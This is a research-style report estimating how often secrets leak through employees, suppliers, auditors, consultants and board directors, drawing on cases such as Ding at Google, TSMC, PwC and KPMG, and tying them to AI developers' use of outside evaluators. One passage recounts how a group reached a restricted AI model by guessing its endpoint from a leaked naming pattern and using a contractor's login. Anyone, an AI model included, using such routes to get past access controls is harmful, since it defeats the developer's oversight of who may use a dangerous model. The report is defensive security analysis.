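*Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a growing number of claims about AI engineers and technology. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. Also in September, Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor over documents that a former Scale employee had allegedly taken with him.

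A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a company may sue on weak evidence for other reasons, such as discouraging other staff from leaving. Greenberg Traurig notes that courts in 2025 repeatedly rejected broad claims that failed to identify the secret precisely. A secret is hard to identify precisely when an engineer remembers it and never copied it. These suits show that AI companies fear losing secrets through departing staff, but they can't be counted as leaks.

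### Linwei Ding and Google

One AI case that went before a jury involved a company's own employee. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the supercomputers on which Google trains its models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded this information to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors said he pasted text from internal files into a notes application on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which made the copying harder to spot. A later indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

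Ding was looking for work in China at the same time. Rongshu, a start-up there, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if Ding was in the office.

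In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

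The convictions establish that Ding took the files, but not that a competitor built anything with them. The leak came through one person with authorised access, so a shorter list of outside partners would have made no difference. Noticing a year of uploads from Google's own network would have helped.

### The TSMC theft

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost secrets to one of its suppliers. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that sells chip-making equipment to TSMC. From 2023 he met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes and asked them to log in to TSMC's systems remotely. The screens were then photographed with a phone, according to the Chinese technology news report *台积电泄密案新进展* (快科技, 2026). He obtained more than ten documents this way, some about TSMC's newest process,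 2-nanometre. Another engineer still at TSMC gave him more material.

The secrets were meant to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids to supply TSMC, the company they were taken from. The judge said Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). In April 2026 the court sentenced him to 10 years, gave three TSMC engineers between two and six years, and fined Tokyo Electron's local unit about $4.8 million. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found that the organisation was involved. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected two appeals in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

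TSMC discovered the theft itself and reported it in July 2025, about two years after it began. Investigators found a copy still on the supplier's cloud storage, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*.

This case belongs in both the employee and the business-partner rows of the table, because people inside TSMC opened the files and a person at a partner firm asked for them. TSMC had never authorised the supplier to hold these documents, but the working relationship created the risk by putting a former colleague who had a use for them in regular contact with people who had access. An AI company could face the same problem if an engineer left to join an evaluator, a chip supplier or a cloud provider, even if the company had shared nothing sensitive with that organisation.

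In July 2026, Taiwan's prosecutors brought another case, indicting a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

### Breaches that involve a third party

Statistics on computer break-ins include some of the strangers missing from court records. The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report, based on data from police forces, firms that respond to hacking incidents, and national computer emergency teams. Verizon defines a breach as an incident in which data are confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and includes more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, according to SOCRadar's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

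Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reported that third parties were involved in 48% of those breaches, up from 30% in the previous edition. The share was 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), so it has roughly tripled in two years.

Verizon's third-party share covers much more than partners losing secrets entrusted to them. It also includes breaches in which attackers used a flaw in software the victim had bought, even if the software's maker never held the victim's data. In the 2026 edition, exploiting such flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in, so some of the rise probably reflects unpatched software rather than careless partners. One failure at a widely used supplier can also lead to hundreds of breaches at its customers, each of which adds to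 the third-party share.

### From Mercor to Claude Mythos

Two linked incidents in spring 2026 show how a secret can escape through organisations that its owner barely controls. Mercor, which Scale AI had sued, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train models for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed a breach linked to tampering with LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI services, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and posted samples of data it said were stolen, including material that referred to Mercor's internal messages. Mercor would not say whether anyone had accessed its customers' data. Meta reportedly paused work with Mercor while it investigated.

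Soon afterwards, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that member's access. It guessed the model's online location from the naming pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models, which it had learned from the Mercor breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The group had reportedly used the model only for harmless tasks such as building websites, partly to avoid attention.

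Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating possible access through a partner's systems and had seen no sign that its own systems were affected, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*. The group provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access itself is hard to doubt, but the link to Mercor rests on a source who spoke to Bloomberg. The group was able to use the model, but nothing in these reports suggests that it got the weights.

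A naming pattern would look trivial on a list of company secrets. It became useful only when someone combined it with a contractor's login, so neither Mercor nor the contractor could have judged the danger from its own information alone. Anthropic could have defended against a guess based on the pattern by limiting access to accounts approved for that particular model, wherever the request came from.

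Suppliers that work for several developers are another concern. The founders of Scale AI and Micro1 have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, and Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. The accusation is unproven, and both critics compete with Mercor for business.

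### A yearly rate for organisations

Verizon's figures don't give *r*, the chance per year that an organisation's copy leaks, because Verizon collects breaches and has no matching count of organisations that had none. The share could be 48% whether one organisation in ten or one in a thousand suffered a breach each year.

A crude estimate is possible for the suppliers that matter most here. If about 20 firms have provided specialist training data to the leading AI developers over the past three years, that makes 60 supplier-years. The one publicly confirmed breach in that time, Mercor's, implies a rate of about 1.7% per supplier per year. The number of firms is a guess, and with only one breach, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to about 9%. Like Grimes's estimates, this one counts only leaks that became public. Even a confirmed breach may not have exposed the files that matter.

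So *r* is probably around 1% or 2% for a firm of this kind, with a wide margin of error. Auditors and consultants may have a different record because confidentiality is central to their business.

### People or organisations?

Employees account for more of the lawsuits than partners do, partly because there are so many more of them. In a hypothetical company where 1,000 employees and ten partner firms know the secrets, the federal split of 52% to 40% would mean that each partner firm accounts for as many cases as about 77 employees. With the state figures, counting only the cases that involved partners alone, it would be about 19. The figures would be lower for a company with fewer employees or more partners, but for most plausible numbers, one more partner firm adds more risk than one more employee.

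At the estimated breach rate of 1.7% a year, one organisation's copy carries about the same risk as 35 people who leak at the high estimate for security clearance holders, or about 2,000 people at the low estimate. If the recipients instead leak at the rate of insiders in takeovers, which was perhaps 0.5% a year, one copy carries only about as much risk as three people. A partner that gives the secret to thirty of its staff then adds far more risk through the staff than through its servers.

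No study has counted both the people and the organisations holding the same set of secrets, so nobody has directly tested which number better predicts losses. On this evidence, the number of organisations is the better guide when each keeps files or login details on its own systems, as suppliers usually do. The number of people is the better guide when outsiders work only on the owner's machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

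Neither count would have identified the two best-documented thefts. Ding was one of Google's own engineers, and Tokyo Electron was not supposed to have TSMC's files. In both cases the owner had correctly decided who should have access, but failed for more than a year to notice what those people were doing with it.

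## How often do auditors and consultants leak what clients and governments tell them?

Nobody appears to have measured whether auditors and consultants keep secrets better than ordinary suppliers do, though they might be expected to, because they depend on clients trusting them with secrets. There are a few well-documented leaks from Australia and the United States, and in most of them the secret went to colleagues in the same firm who had a commercial use for it.

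### PwC Australia and the tax plans

The "Big Four" accounting networks (PwC, Deloitte, EY and KPMG) audit most large listed companies and also sell tax advice and consulting. Peter Collins, a partner who led PwC Australia's international tax practice, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Australian Treasury in December 2013 so he could advise on new laws against tax avoidance by multinationals.

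According to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023), Collins passed what he learned to colleagues in Australia and overseas, and some of them passed it to clients or potential clients. PwC staff used it to sell companies ways around a law that took effect in January 2016. The first round of this work earned PwC at least A$2.5 million and put A$180 million a year in tax at risk.

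The Treasury had authorised one person, but 63 current or former PwC partners and staff received at least one email containing confidential information about the law. Most of them may have done nothing wrong. PwC said the email went to two large distribution lists and nothing in it showed that it broke a confidence. The firm identified only four people, all former partners, as involved in the breach. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The PwC breach of confidentiality obligations*, a review by the law firm Linklaters found that six people outside Australia should have asked whether the information was confidential. PwC's international body refused to give Parliament the review.

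The tax office found the leak by accident. In April 2016 it noticed companies working to avoid the new law, and it later demanded documents from all four big firms. PwC withheld many of its documents by claiming legal privilege, but by the end of 2017 the tax office had found emails suggesting a breach. Secrecy law prevented it from telling the Treasury about them. A few weeks later, in February 2018, Collins signed his third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

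The federal police looked at some of the documents in 2018 and thought there was too little evidence to act. In 2020, the tax office referred the matter to the Tax Practitioners Board, which licenses tax advisers. The public learned of it in January 2023, nine years after Collins signed his first agreement.

The formal penalties were light. The board cancelled Collins's registration and barred him from reapplying for two years, and the financial regulator banned him from financial services for eight years. An accountants' professional body fined PwC A$50,000, the most it could impose at the time.

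PwC lost far more in business. When the scandal broke, it had 188 federal contracts worth about A$507 million, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). By June 2025 it had three, worth about A$12 million. Much of that drop came from PwC selling its government consulting business, but the firm also agreed not to bid for new federal work from April 2024 to July 2025. The federal police had been using PwC as their internal auditor but ended their contracts with the firm, according to The Canberra Times' *AFP has terminated all PwC contracts as investigation continues* (2024). The police opened a criminal investigation in 2023, which was still open in mid-2025.

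### KPMG and the inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Each year it picks a sample of a firm's audits and keeps the list secret so the firm can't tidy up those files in advance. Its staff promise to keep these inspection plans confidential even after they leave the board.

In 2015, KPMG, whose inspection results had been worse than its competitors', hired Brian Sweet, an inspections official at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. According to US prosecutors, Sweet brought confidential documents, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, and his new superiors asked about the list within days. Cynthia Holder moved from the PCAOB to KPMG a few months later. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the regulator and wanted a job at KPMG, gave her the lists for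 2016 and 2017.

Senior partners used the 2016 list to have staff recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. In early 2017 Sweet also tipped off partners who ran audits on the new list. One partner who heard about this reported it, and KPMG's lawyers told the regulators. The firm dismissed five partners and another employee that April.

KPMG paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $50 million in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams. Prosecutors charged six people, four of whom pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner, David Middendorf, of fraud. A court threw out both jury convictions in 2023, after appeal judges had ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not the kind of property that fraud laws protect. The fine and the firings were therefore more lasting punishments than the jury convictions.

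### Charles Littlejohn and the tax returns

Charles Littlejohn worked on contracts with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Federal law makes it a crime for a contractor to disclose a tax return. Prosecutors said he went back to this work in 2017 to get President Donald Trump's tax returns. He ran broad searches that did not name Trump and moved the results through a private website to avoid the agency's checks on large downloads.

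Littlejohn gave Trump's tax records to the *New York Times*, which published its findings in September 2020. He then took data on thousands of the richest Americans and gave it to the news organisation ProPublica, which began publishing stories in June 2021. He pleaded guilty to one count in October 2023, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum. The IRS eventually said the leaks affected more than 400,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses.

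The government did not punish Booz Allen until January 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cancelled all 31 of the department's contracts with the firm. He said that Booz Allen had failed to protect sensitive data. The Treasury valued the contracts at $4.8 million a year and $21 million in total, a tiny amount for a firm with annual revenue of about $12 billion, though the announcement damaged its reputation. Booz Allen replied that it held no taxpayer data on its own systems and had no way to monitor what its staff did on government systems.

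When a contractor works on the owner's machines, only the owner can see which files the contractor opens, but the contractor's employer chooses, trains and supervises them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR splits responsibility in the same way.

### KPMG Australia and the board papers

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to find a leak inside a firm. A whistleblower at KPMG Australia raised concerns in 2024. In March 2026 Senator Deborah O'Neill told Parliament that, according to the whistleblower, KPMG partners had used confidential board papers from the property company Lendlease, an audit client, to help them bid for the audits of the bank Westpac and the property group Dexus (The Business Times, *KPMG Australia COO steps down amid growing audit client leak scandal*).

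KPMG's own investigation did not substantiate the allegations, and an outside law firm reviewed and supported that investigation. In December 2025 another law firm, Allens, also found the claims unsubstantiated or short of evidence, according to People Matters' *What the KPMG Australia scandal reveals about leadership culture and corporate accountability*. KPMG Australia's *Investigation into whistleblower allegations* admitted in May 2026 that client documents had improperly circulated inside the firm and that the earlier inquiries had fallen short. Accounting Times' *KPMG discloses new evidence to regulators regarding whistleblower allegations* reported that Allens, which was still investigating, later found evidence that a senior partner had kept Lendlease information in her office locker, which she had denied.

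Staff had also shared sensitive information about the telecoms company Optus with a KPMG team bidding to audit its rival Telstra, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026). This case is the closest of these to what AI developers fear, because one company's information reached people trying to win work from its direct competitor. There is no public evidence that Telstra received any of it.

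The firm's chief executive, chairman and head of audit have all resigned or left their posts. KPMG agreed not to bid for new federal work until February 2027, and federal work made up 9.5% of its revenue in the 2026 financial year, according to The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* (2026). Realtid's *KPMG:s globala chefsjurist lämnar* reports that Lendlease, the insurer IAG and the investment bank Macquarie have left KPMG, and that the firm has cut hundreds of jobs. It adds that ANZ will also replace KPMG after 57 years, although the bank gave the length of the relationship as its reason.

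### Colleagues with a use for the secret

In the PwC case and the two KPMG cases, one person with authorised access passed the secret to colleagues, and the firm stood to gain from it. PwC could use the secret to sell tax advice, KPMG in the United States to pass its inspections, and KPMG Australia to win audits.

Passing a secret to a colleague is easier than selling it to a stranger. The leaker doesn't have to find a buyer or accept a payment, and sharing useful information with a colleague looks like ordinary teamwork. The colleague may not know that the information is secret. The leaker is rewarded later, through promotion or a share of the profits.

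The Collins case also shows that counting only the people bound by a confidentiality agreement can miss many recipients. The Treasury's agreement bound Collins, but he worked in a firm full of people whose clients the new law would affect. At the illustrative leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per person per year, the 63 people on the emails would add a yearly risk of about 6% that at least one of them leaks the information further. That figure excludes the emails, which were themselves a leak.

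None of the three firms prevented its leak, and only KPMG in the United States reported it soon after an employee spoke up. PwC's audit practice had better controls than the rest of the firm, according to an independent review, but the failures at KPMG Australia were in audit. According to its *Action Plan* (2026), KPMG Australia has since introduced a new confidentiality policy and promised stronger barriers between teams. It is too early to tell whether these measures work.

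Littlejohn doesn't fit this pattern. He acted alone, Booz Allen had no use for the tax returns, and he gave them to journalists because he thought the public should see them. His case is more like those of Edward Snowden, who was also working for Booz Allen when he leaked the NSA files, and Thomas Tamm. Two famous leakers from one firm are weak evidence that its staff are unusually unreliable, because Booz Allen supplies the government with a very large number of people with access to secrets.

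### Do rivals learn from each other through a shared auditor?

Scandals reveal only the leaks that somebody exposed. Economists have looked for subtler leaks by studying whether companies that share an auditor or adviser behave as if it passes information between them.

*Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice* (Aobdia, 2015) found that companies' fear of exposing information to rivals affects which auditor they choose. Kang, Lennox and Pandey found that clients are also wary of sharing an individual audit partner with a competitor. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2010) found that direct competitors tend to avoid sharing an investment bank. These studies measure what clients fear. The clients could be wrong about the risk, or they could be right and have prevented many leaks by choosing a different firm.

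Mergers provide a more direct test, because a buyer that learns about its target from a shared auditor should be able to pay less. *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2016) found that the buyer and target had the same auditor in nearly a quarter of acquisitions of public companies. In those deals, buyers made lower opening offers and paid smaller premiums over the market price, and the target's shares rose less. The effects were stronger when the same local office audited both companies.

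Part of this may have an innocent explanation. *Common Auditors in M&A Transactions* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2016) also found that buyers' shares did better in such deals, and suggested that a common auditor reduces uncertainty for both sides. Two sets of accounts prepared under one firm's methods are easier to compare, even if the auditor reveals no secrets. But less uncertainty alone doesn't obviously explain why the target's shareholders get less. The buyer may also know the target better because companies that share a local office tend to be near each other. The studies are consistent with some information passing through shared auditors, but they don't show it directly.

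Research on whether banks leak clients' information is mixed. *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) found little evidence that banks' trading clients profited from information the banks had gained as advisers or lenders. Acharya and Johnson's results for bank lenders, described earlier, point the other way. The results may differ because the studies examined different secrets and markets.

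### The missing base rate

Nobody appears to have published the share of auditors' or consultants' client engagements in which confidential information leaked. That share would be hard to calculate because firms don't record improper conversations between colleagues, and KPMG Australia failed to confirm a real breach even when an employee reported it.

The nearest published figure comes from a study cited in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which found that third parties caused 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers many kinds of suppliers and comes without a total number of supplier relationships, so it can't be turned into a rate.

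The 2019 theft of Capital One's customer data is poor evidence that reviewers misuse what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite it as an example, saying that an Amazon Web Services insider found the weakness while reviewing the bank's security. But prosecutors said that Paige Thompson, who had left Amazon years earlier, scanned the internet for badly configured accounts.

Two of Australia's four big firms are known to have misused confidential information between 2013 and 2026. That is two cases in 56 firm-years, which gives a very crude estimate of about 3.6% per firm per year (95% confidence interval about 0.4% to 13%). The estimate is biased upward because the count starts in the year Collins signed his first agreement, and downward because some cases may have gone undiscovered.

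A client cares about the chance that its own secret leaks. If each firm holds confidential information from 1,000 clients at a time (a guess), the four firms accumulated 56,000 client-years. The known victims are the Treasury, Lendlease and Optus, or about 5 leaks per 100,000 client-years. If only one leak in ten is discovered, the rate is about 5 per 10,000 client-years. Both rates are far below the 1.7% a year estimated earlier for training-data suppliers, but that estimate counted break-ins at firms with few customers.

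Averages of this kind understate the risk for a client whose secrets are unusually useful to someone else in the firm. Most audit files are of little use to the auditor's colleagues, but a government's unpublished tax plans were worth millions to PwC's tax practice, so the risk of a leak was higher.

### Assessors who work for several AI developers

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who review several AI companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge (know-how that nobody has written down) from one company to another. They cite the study by Kang and colleagues, which measured clients' worries and does not establish how often such transfers happen. Both Charnock and colleagues and Homewood and colleagues call leaks by outside reviewers unlikely, but neither paper gives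 a rate, and the evidence above isn't enough to estimate one.

The way information leaked at PwC is most relevant to assessors that also sell other services. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, advises many other companies on using AI, and its consultants could profit from knowing what an unreleased model will do or when it will be released. METR has no such business, so its staff have fewer colleagues who could profit from Anthropic's secrets. Staff at a nonprofit can still be tempted to use what they learn at one developer to do better work at another, perhaps without noticing.

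Information can also leak through recruitment, as in the KPMG–PCAOB case, where KPMG got its first inspection list by hiring someone who already had it. An AI developer could hire an evaluator who has spent months inside a competitor and, even without stolen files, learn how the competitor trained its models from what the evaluator remembers. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly fear this, and their own departing employees create the same risk.

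Homewood and colleagues compare possible reviewers and rate the Big Four "high" for handling sensitive information, partly because they work for defence and national security clients, and AI evaluation firms "medium". Those ratings may fairly reflect how well each group keeps hackers out. But the PwC and KPMG partners already had authorised access, and their firms' experience with sensitive work did not stop them. The cases don't establish that the Big Four leak more than small evaluators, since a lapse at a small nonprofit would attract less attention and fewer investigators.

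PwC and KPMG could lose a client or a whole line of business and survive, whereas an AI evaluator trusted by only a few developers could lose all of them after one proven leak. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to prevent leaks, but also a reason to hide one. However, auditors can lose a licence, while no licensing body can yet bar an AI evaluator from the profession.

Evaluators may also have a stronger motive to leak to the public. An audit partner rarely thinks that a client's board papers reveal a public danger, but people who assess AI models for catastrophic risks may come to think that a developer's confidential information does. Littlejohn's case is more relevant to that risk, because he broke the law to publish something he thought people should know.

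Developers that share an evaluator also depend on each other for warnings. The Australian tax office could not tell the Treasury that its adviser, Collins, was under suspicion, so the Treasury trusted him for longer. If Anthropic caught an evaluator misusing its information, OpenAI might not find out, even with the same person working in its offices, unless the companies' contracts required the evaluator to tell both.

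## How often do company boards leak, and what happens when they do?

A large company's board typically has about ten directors, who appoint the chief executive, approve major spending and can see almost all of the company's information. Before a meeting they may receive unpublished results, takeover plans and legal advice. Most are part-time outsiders with careers or investments elsewhere, and many, like some evaluators, serve several organisations at once.

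### What directors and observers owe the company

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set most of the rules. Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, so they must put its interests ahead of their own, and Delaware courts treat confidentiality as one of those duties. In 2012 a Delaware judge found that a director of Shocking Technologies had breached his duty of loyalty by giving confidential information to an investor, though the court later vacated the ruling.

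Some companies also let observers attend board meetings. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (2026), observers receive confidential information but have no vote and no fiduciary duties. A 2015 agreement at the chip-equipment maker Axcelis gave observers all the written information that went to the full board. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

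An observer who sees the same papers as a director poses much the same leak risk, but a company usually has only a contract to enforce against the observer. The company may also get less oversight from an observer than from a director. The study behind the post found that when an investor campaigning for changes won the right to appoint an observer, share prices fell relative to similar cases without one.

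### The investor behind the seat

Investors often choose directors, and Delaware law has no simple rule on what those directors may tell the investors who chose them. *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*, by Weinstein, Richter and de Wied, describes two situations in which courts have allowed sharing. In one, the investor has the right to appoint the director, by contract or through its votes. In the other, the director controls the investor or owes it fiduciary duties, as the manager of an investment fund does. Courts reason that such a director has only "one brain" and can't keep the company's information out of decisions made for the fund.

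In the 2024 case *Icahn Partners v. deSouza*, funds linked to the investor Carl Icahn owned less than 2% of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, and shareholders had elected one of the funds' nominees to its board. He gave the funds confidential and legally privileged documents, which they used to draft a lawsuit against current and former Illumina directors. The court ruled that he had no right to share them. The funds had no power to appoint him, and his job at another Icahn company did not make him a fiduciary of the funds. He had also agreed to Illumina's code of conduct, which prohibited such sharing.

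A year earlier, in *Hyde Park v. FairXchange*, the same court had treated investors with their own appointee on the board as entitled even to the company's privileged communications, according to Faegre Drinker's *Closing the Circle* (2024). Many agreements give an investor the right to "designate nominees", which can make it hard to tell whether the investor is nominating or appointing a director.

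An AI company that gives a cloud provider the right to appoint a director may also give the provider access to whatever the director learns. The company would then be sharing information with an organisation as well as a person.

### Rajat Gupta and Goldman Sachs

On 23 September 2008, during the financial crisis, the directors of the investment bank Goldman Sachs met by phone and approved a $5 billion investment by Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. About a minute after the call ended, one of the directors, Rajat Gupta, phoned Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund Galleon. Galleon bought Goldman shares just before the market closed, and Goldman announced the investment that evening.

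A month later, the directors learned by telephone that Goldman was heading for a quarterly loss. Gupta called Rajaratnam within seconds of hanging up, and Galleon sold Goldman shares the next morning.

In 2012 a jury convicted Gupta of conspiracy and three counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on two other counts. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $5 million. Prosecutors did not allege that Gupta had traded on the news himself, but he had invested with Rajaratnam and hoped to do more business with him.

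The FBI discovered the leak, not Goldman. It was already tapping Rajaratnam's phone in a wider investigation and recorded him telling a colleague that he had heard about the loss from someone on Goldman's board. Investigators could then match Gupta's calls to the times of the meetings. Even though so few people were in the meetings, Gupta's lawyers could argue that Rajaratnam had other sources inside Goldman.

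### The hunt at Hewlett-Packard

In early 2005, newspapers reported that directors of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) were unhappy with the chief executive, Carly Fiorina, who left soon afterwards. Patricia Dunn, the new chair, ordered an investigation into the source of the leak, and another after the news site CNET described a board strategy discussion in January 2006.

The investigators impersonated directors and journalists to get their phone records from telephone companies, a practice known as pretexting. They also followed people and sent a reporter an email designed to reveal whom she forwarded it to.

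The records pointed to George Keyworth, a director for about 20 years. In May 2006 he admitted speaking to CNET, said he would have told the board if asked, and refused to resign. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest at the investigation's methods. HP did not disclose his reason, but the story became public in September.

Dunn and Keyworth then left the board, and HP's top lawyer resigned. HP paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case with California. The state also brought criminal charges against Dunn and four others, but a judge dismissed the case against her in 2007. The investigation did HP far more harm than the leak, since the CNET article had described the company's plans in general terms and did no obvious damage to the business.

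### Shivon Zilis and OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in February 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. Messages from Shivon Zilis became public through his lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Zilis had worked for several of Musk's companies and advised OpenAI since 2016. She was an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023 and has four children with Musk.

After Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, Zilis asked him by text whether she should "stay close and friendly with OpenAI to keep info flowing" (Gold, 2026, *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness*). He told her to stay close and said he planned to recruit OpenAI staff for Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers argued that she had kept him informed of the company's decisions. They also alleged that, while she was a director, she knew of his plan for a competitor before it became public.

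Zilis denied passing board secrets to Musk. She testified that her earlier role had been to help the founders communicate, and that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk after joining the board (Local News Matters, 2026). Asked whether she had funnelled information to him as a director, she answered "Funnel? Certainly not", according to Mint's *Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial*. While on the board, she had voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk strongly criticised.

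The 2018 text is evidence of an arrangement to pass on information, but it was written two years before she became a director. Press reports have sometimes been unclear about this timing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, for example, calls her a "fellow board member" when describing an email she sent Musk in 2017. It is also unclear whether her updates were leaks in the sense used here, because the other founders may have expected her to keep Musk informed while he was still a donor or possible investor.

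If she knew about Musk's plans while on OpenAI's board, that would be a conflict of interest, but it would not show that she gave him OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the board let her stay because she had described the relationship as platonic. The trial did not settle any of this. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

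### Do leaks increase when an investor's director arrives?

In *Activist Directors and Agency Costs*, Coffee, Jackson and colleagues (2019) tried to measure leaks from boards. They examined 475 agreements from 2000 to 2015 that each gave a board seat to a representative of an activist investor, meaning one who buys shares to press for changes. They tested whether share prices began to anticipate the company's announcements after the new director arrived.

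For each announcement, they measured how much of the share price's movement happened early:

leakage = (price change from five days before to one day before) ÷ (price change from five days before to the day itself)

If a share rises from $10 to $11 by the day before an announcement and to $12 on the day itself, about half the rise came before the announcement, so leakage is about 50%. Coffee and colleagues compared leakage in the four months before and after each director gained access, excluding the three weeks on either side, and then compared the change with that at similar companies.

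The ratio is unreliable when the total price change is close to zero, so the researchers used two methods. One gave those cases little weight, and the other dropped announcements where the ratio fell outside 0 to 1. They also repeated the first method with a different comparison group, made up of companies that an activist had targeted without reaching an agreement. The table shows the extra rise in leakage, in percentage points.

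| Method | All agreements | Activist's employee joined the board | Only non-employees joined | Agreement restricted sharing | Agreement had no such rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| Restricted to 0–1 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 4.5 | 49.9 |
| Weighted, other activist targets | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 14.3 | 10.1 |

Leakage rose under all three methods, and the overall results are unlikely to be due to chance. Coffee and colleagues also found more trading in share options before announcements and wider gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices, which suggests that dealers suspected others of knowing more. But the rise in leakage was no longer distinguishable from zero when the analysis covered a full year on either side.

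They attribute the increase mainly to activists' employees, but their figures don't support that, since the estimates for other directors are about as large. The benefit of a confidentiality rule is also doubtful, because the pattern reverses when the other comparison group is used.

The study also doesn't show who traded or whether anyone broke the law. About 64% of the agreements had no publicly disclosed confidentiality terms, and some of the rest allowed the director to share information with the investor's staff and advisers if they promised to keep it secret. One board seat can therefore give many people access to the information.

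Leakage measured this way is a share of price movements, so it can't be converted into a leak rate per director. Ahern's insider trading cases, which covered five years of American enforcement, included 24 company directors, enough for a crude estimate. If about 4,000 listed companies had nine directors each, that is 24 cases in 180,000 director-years, or about 130 per million directors a year. If the authorities caught only one in ten, the rate would be about 1,300 per million, nearly three times the high estimate for people with security clearances. The estimate may include directors who traded without telling anyone, and it omits leaks to the press and competitors.

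### Directors with seats on several boards

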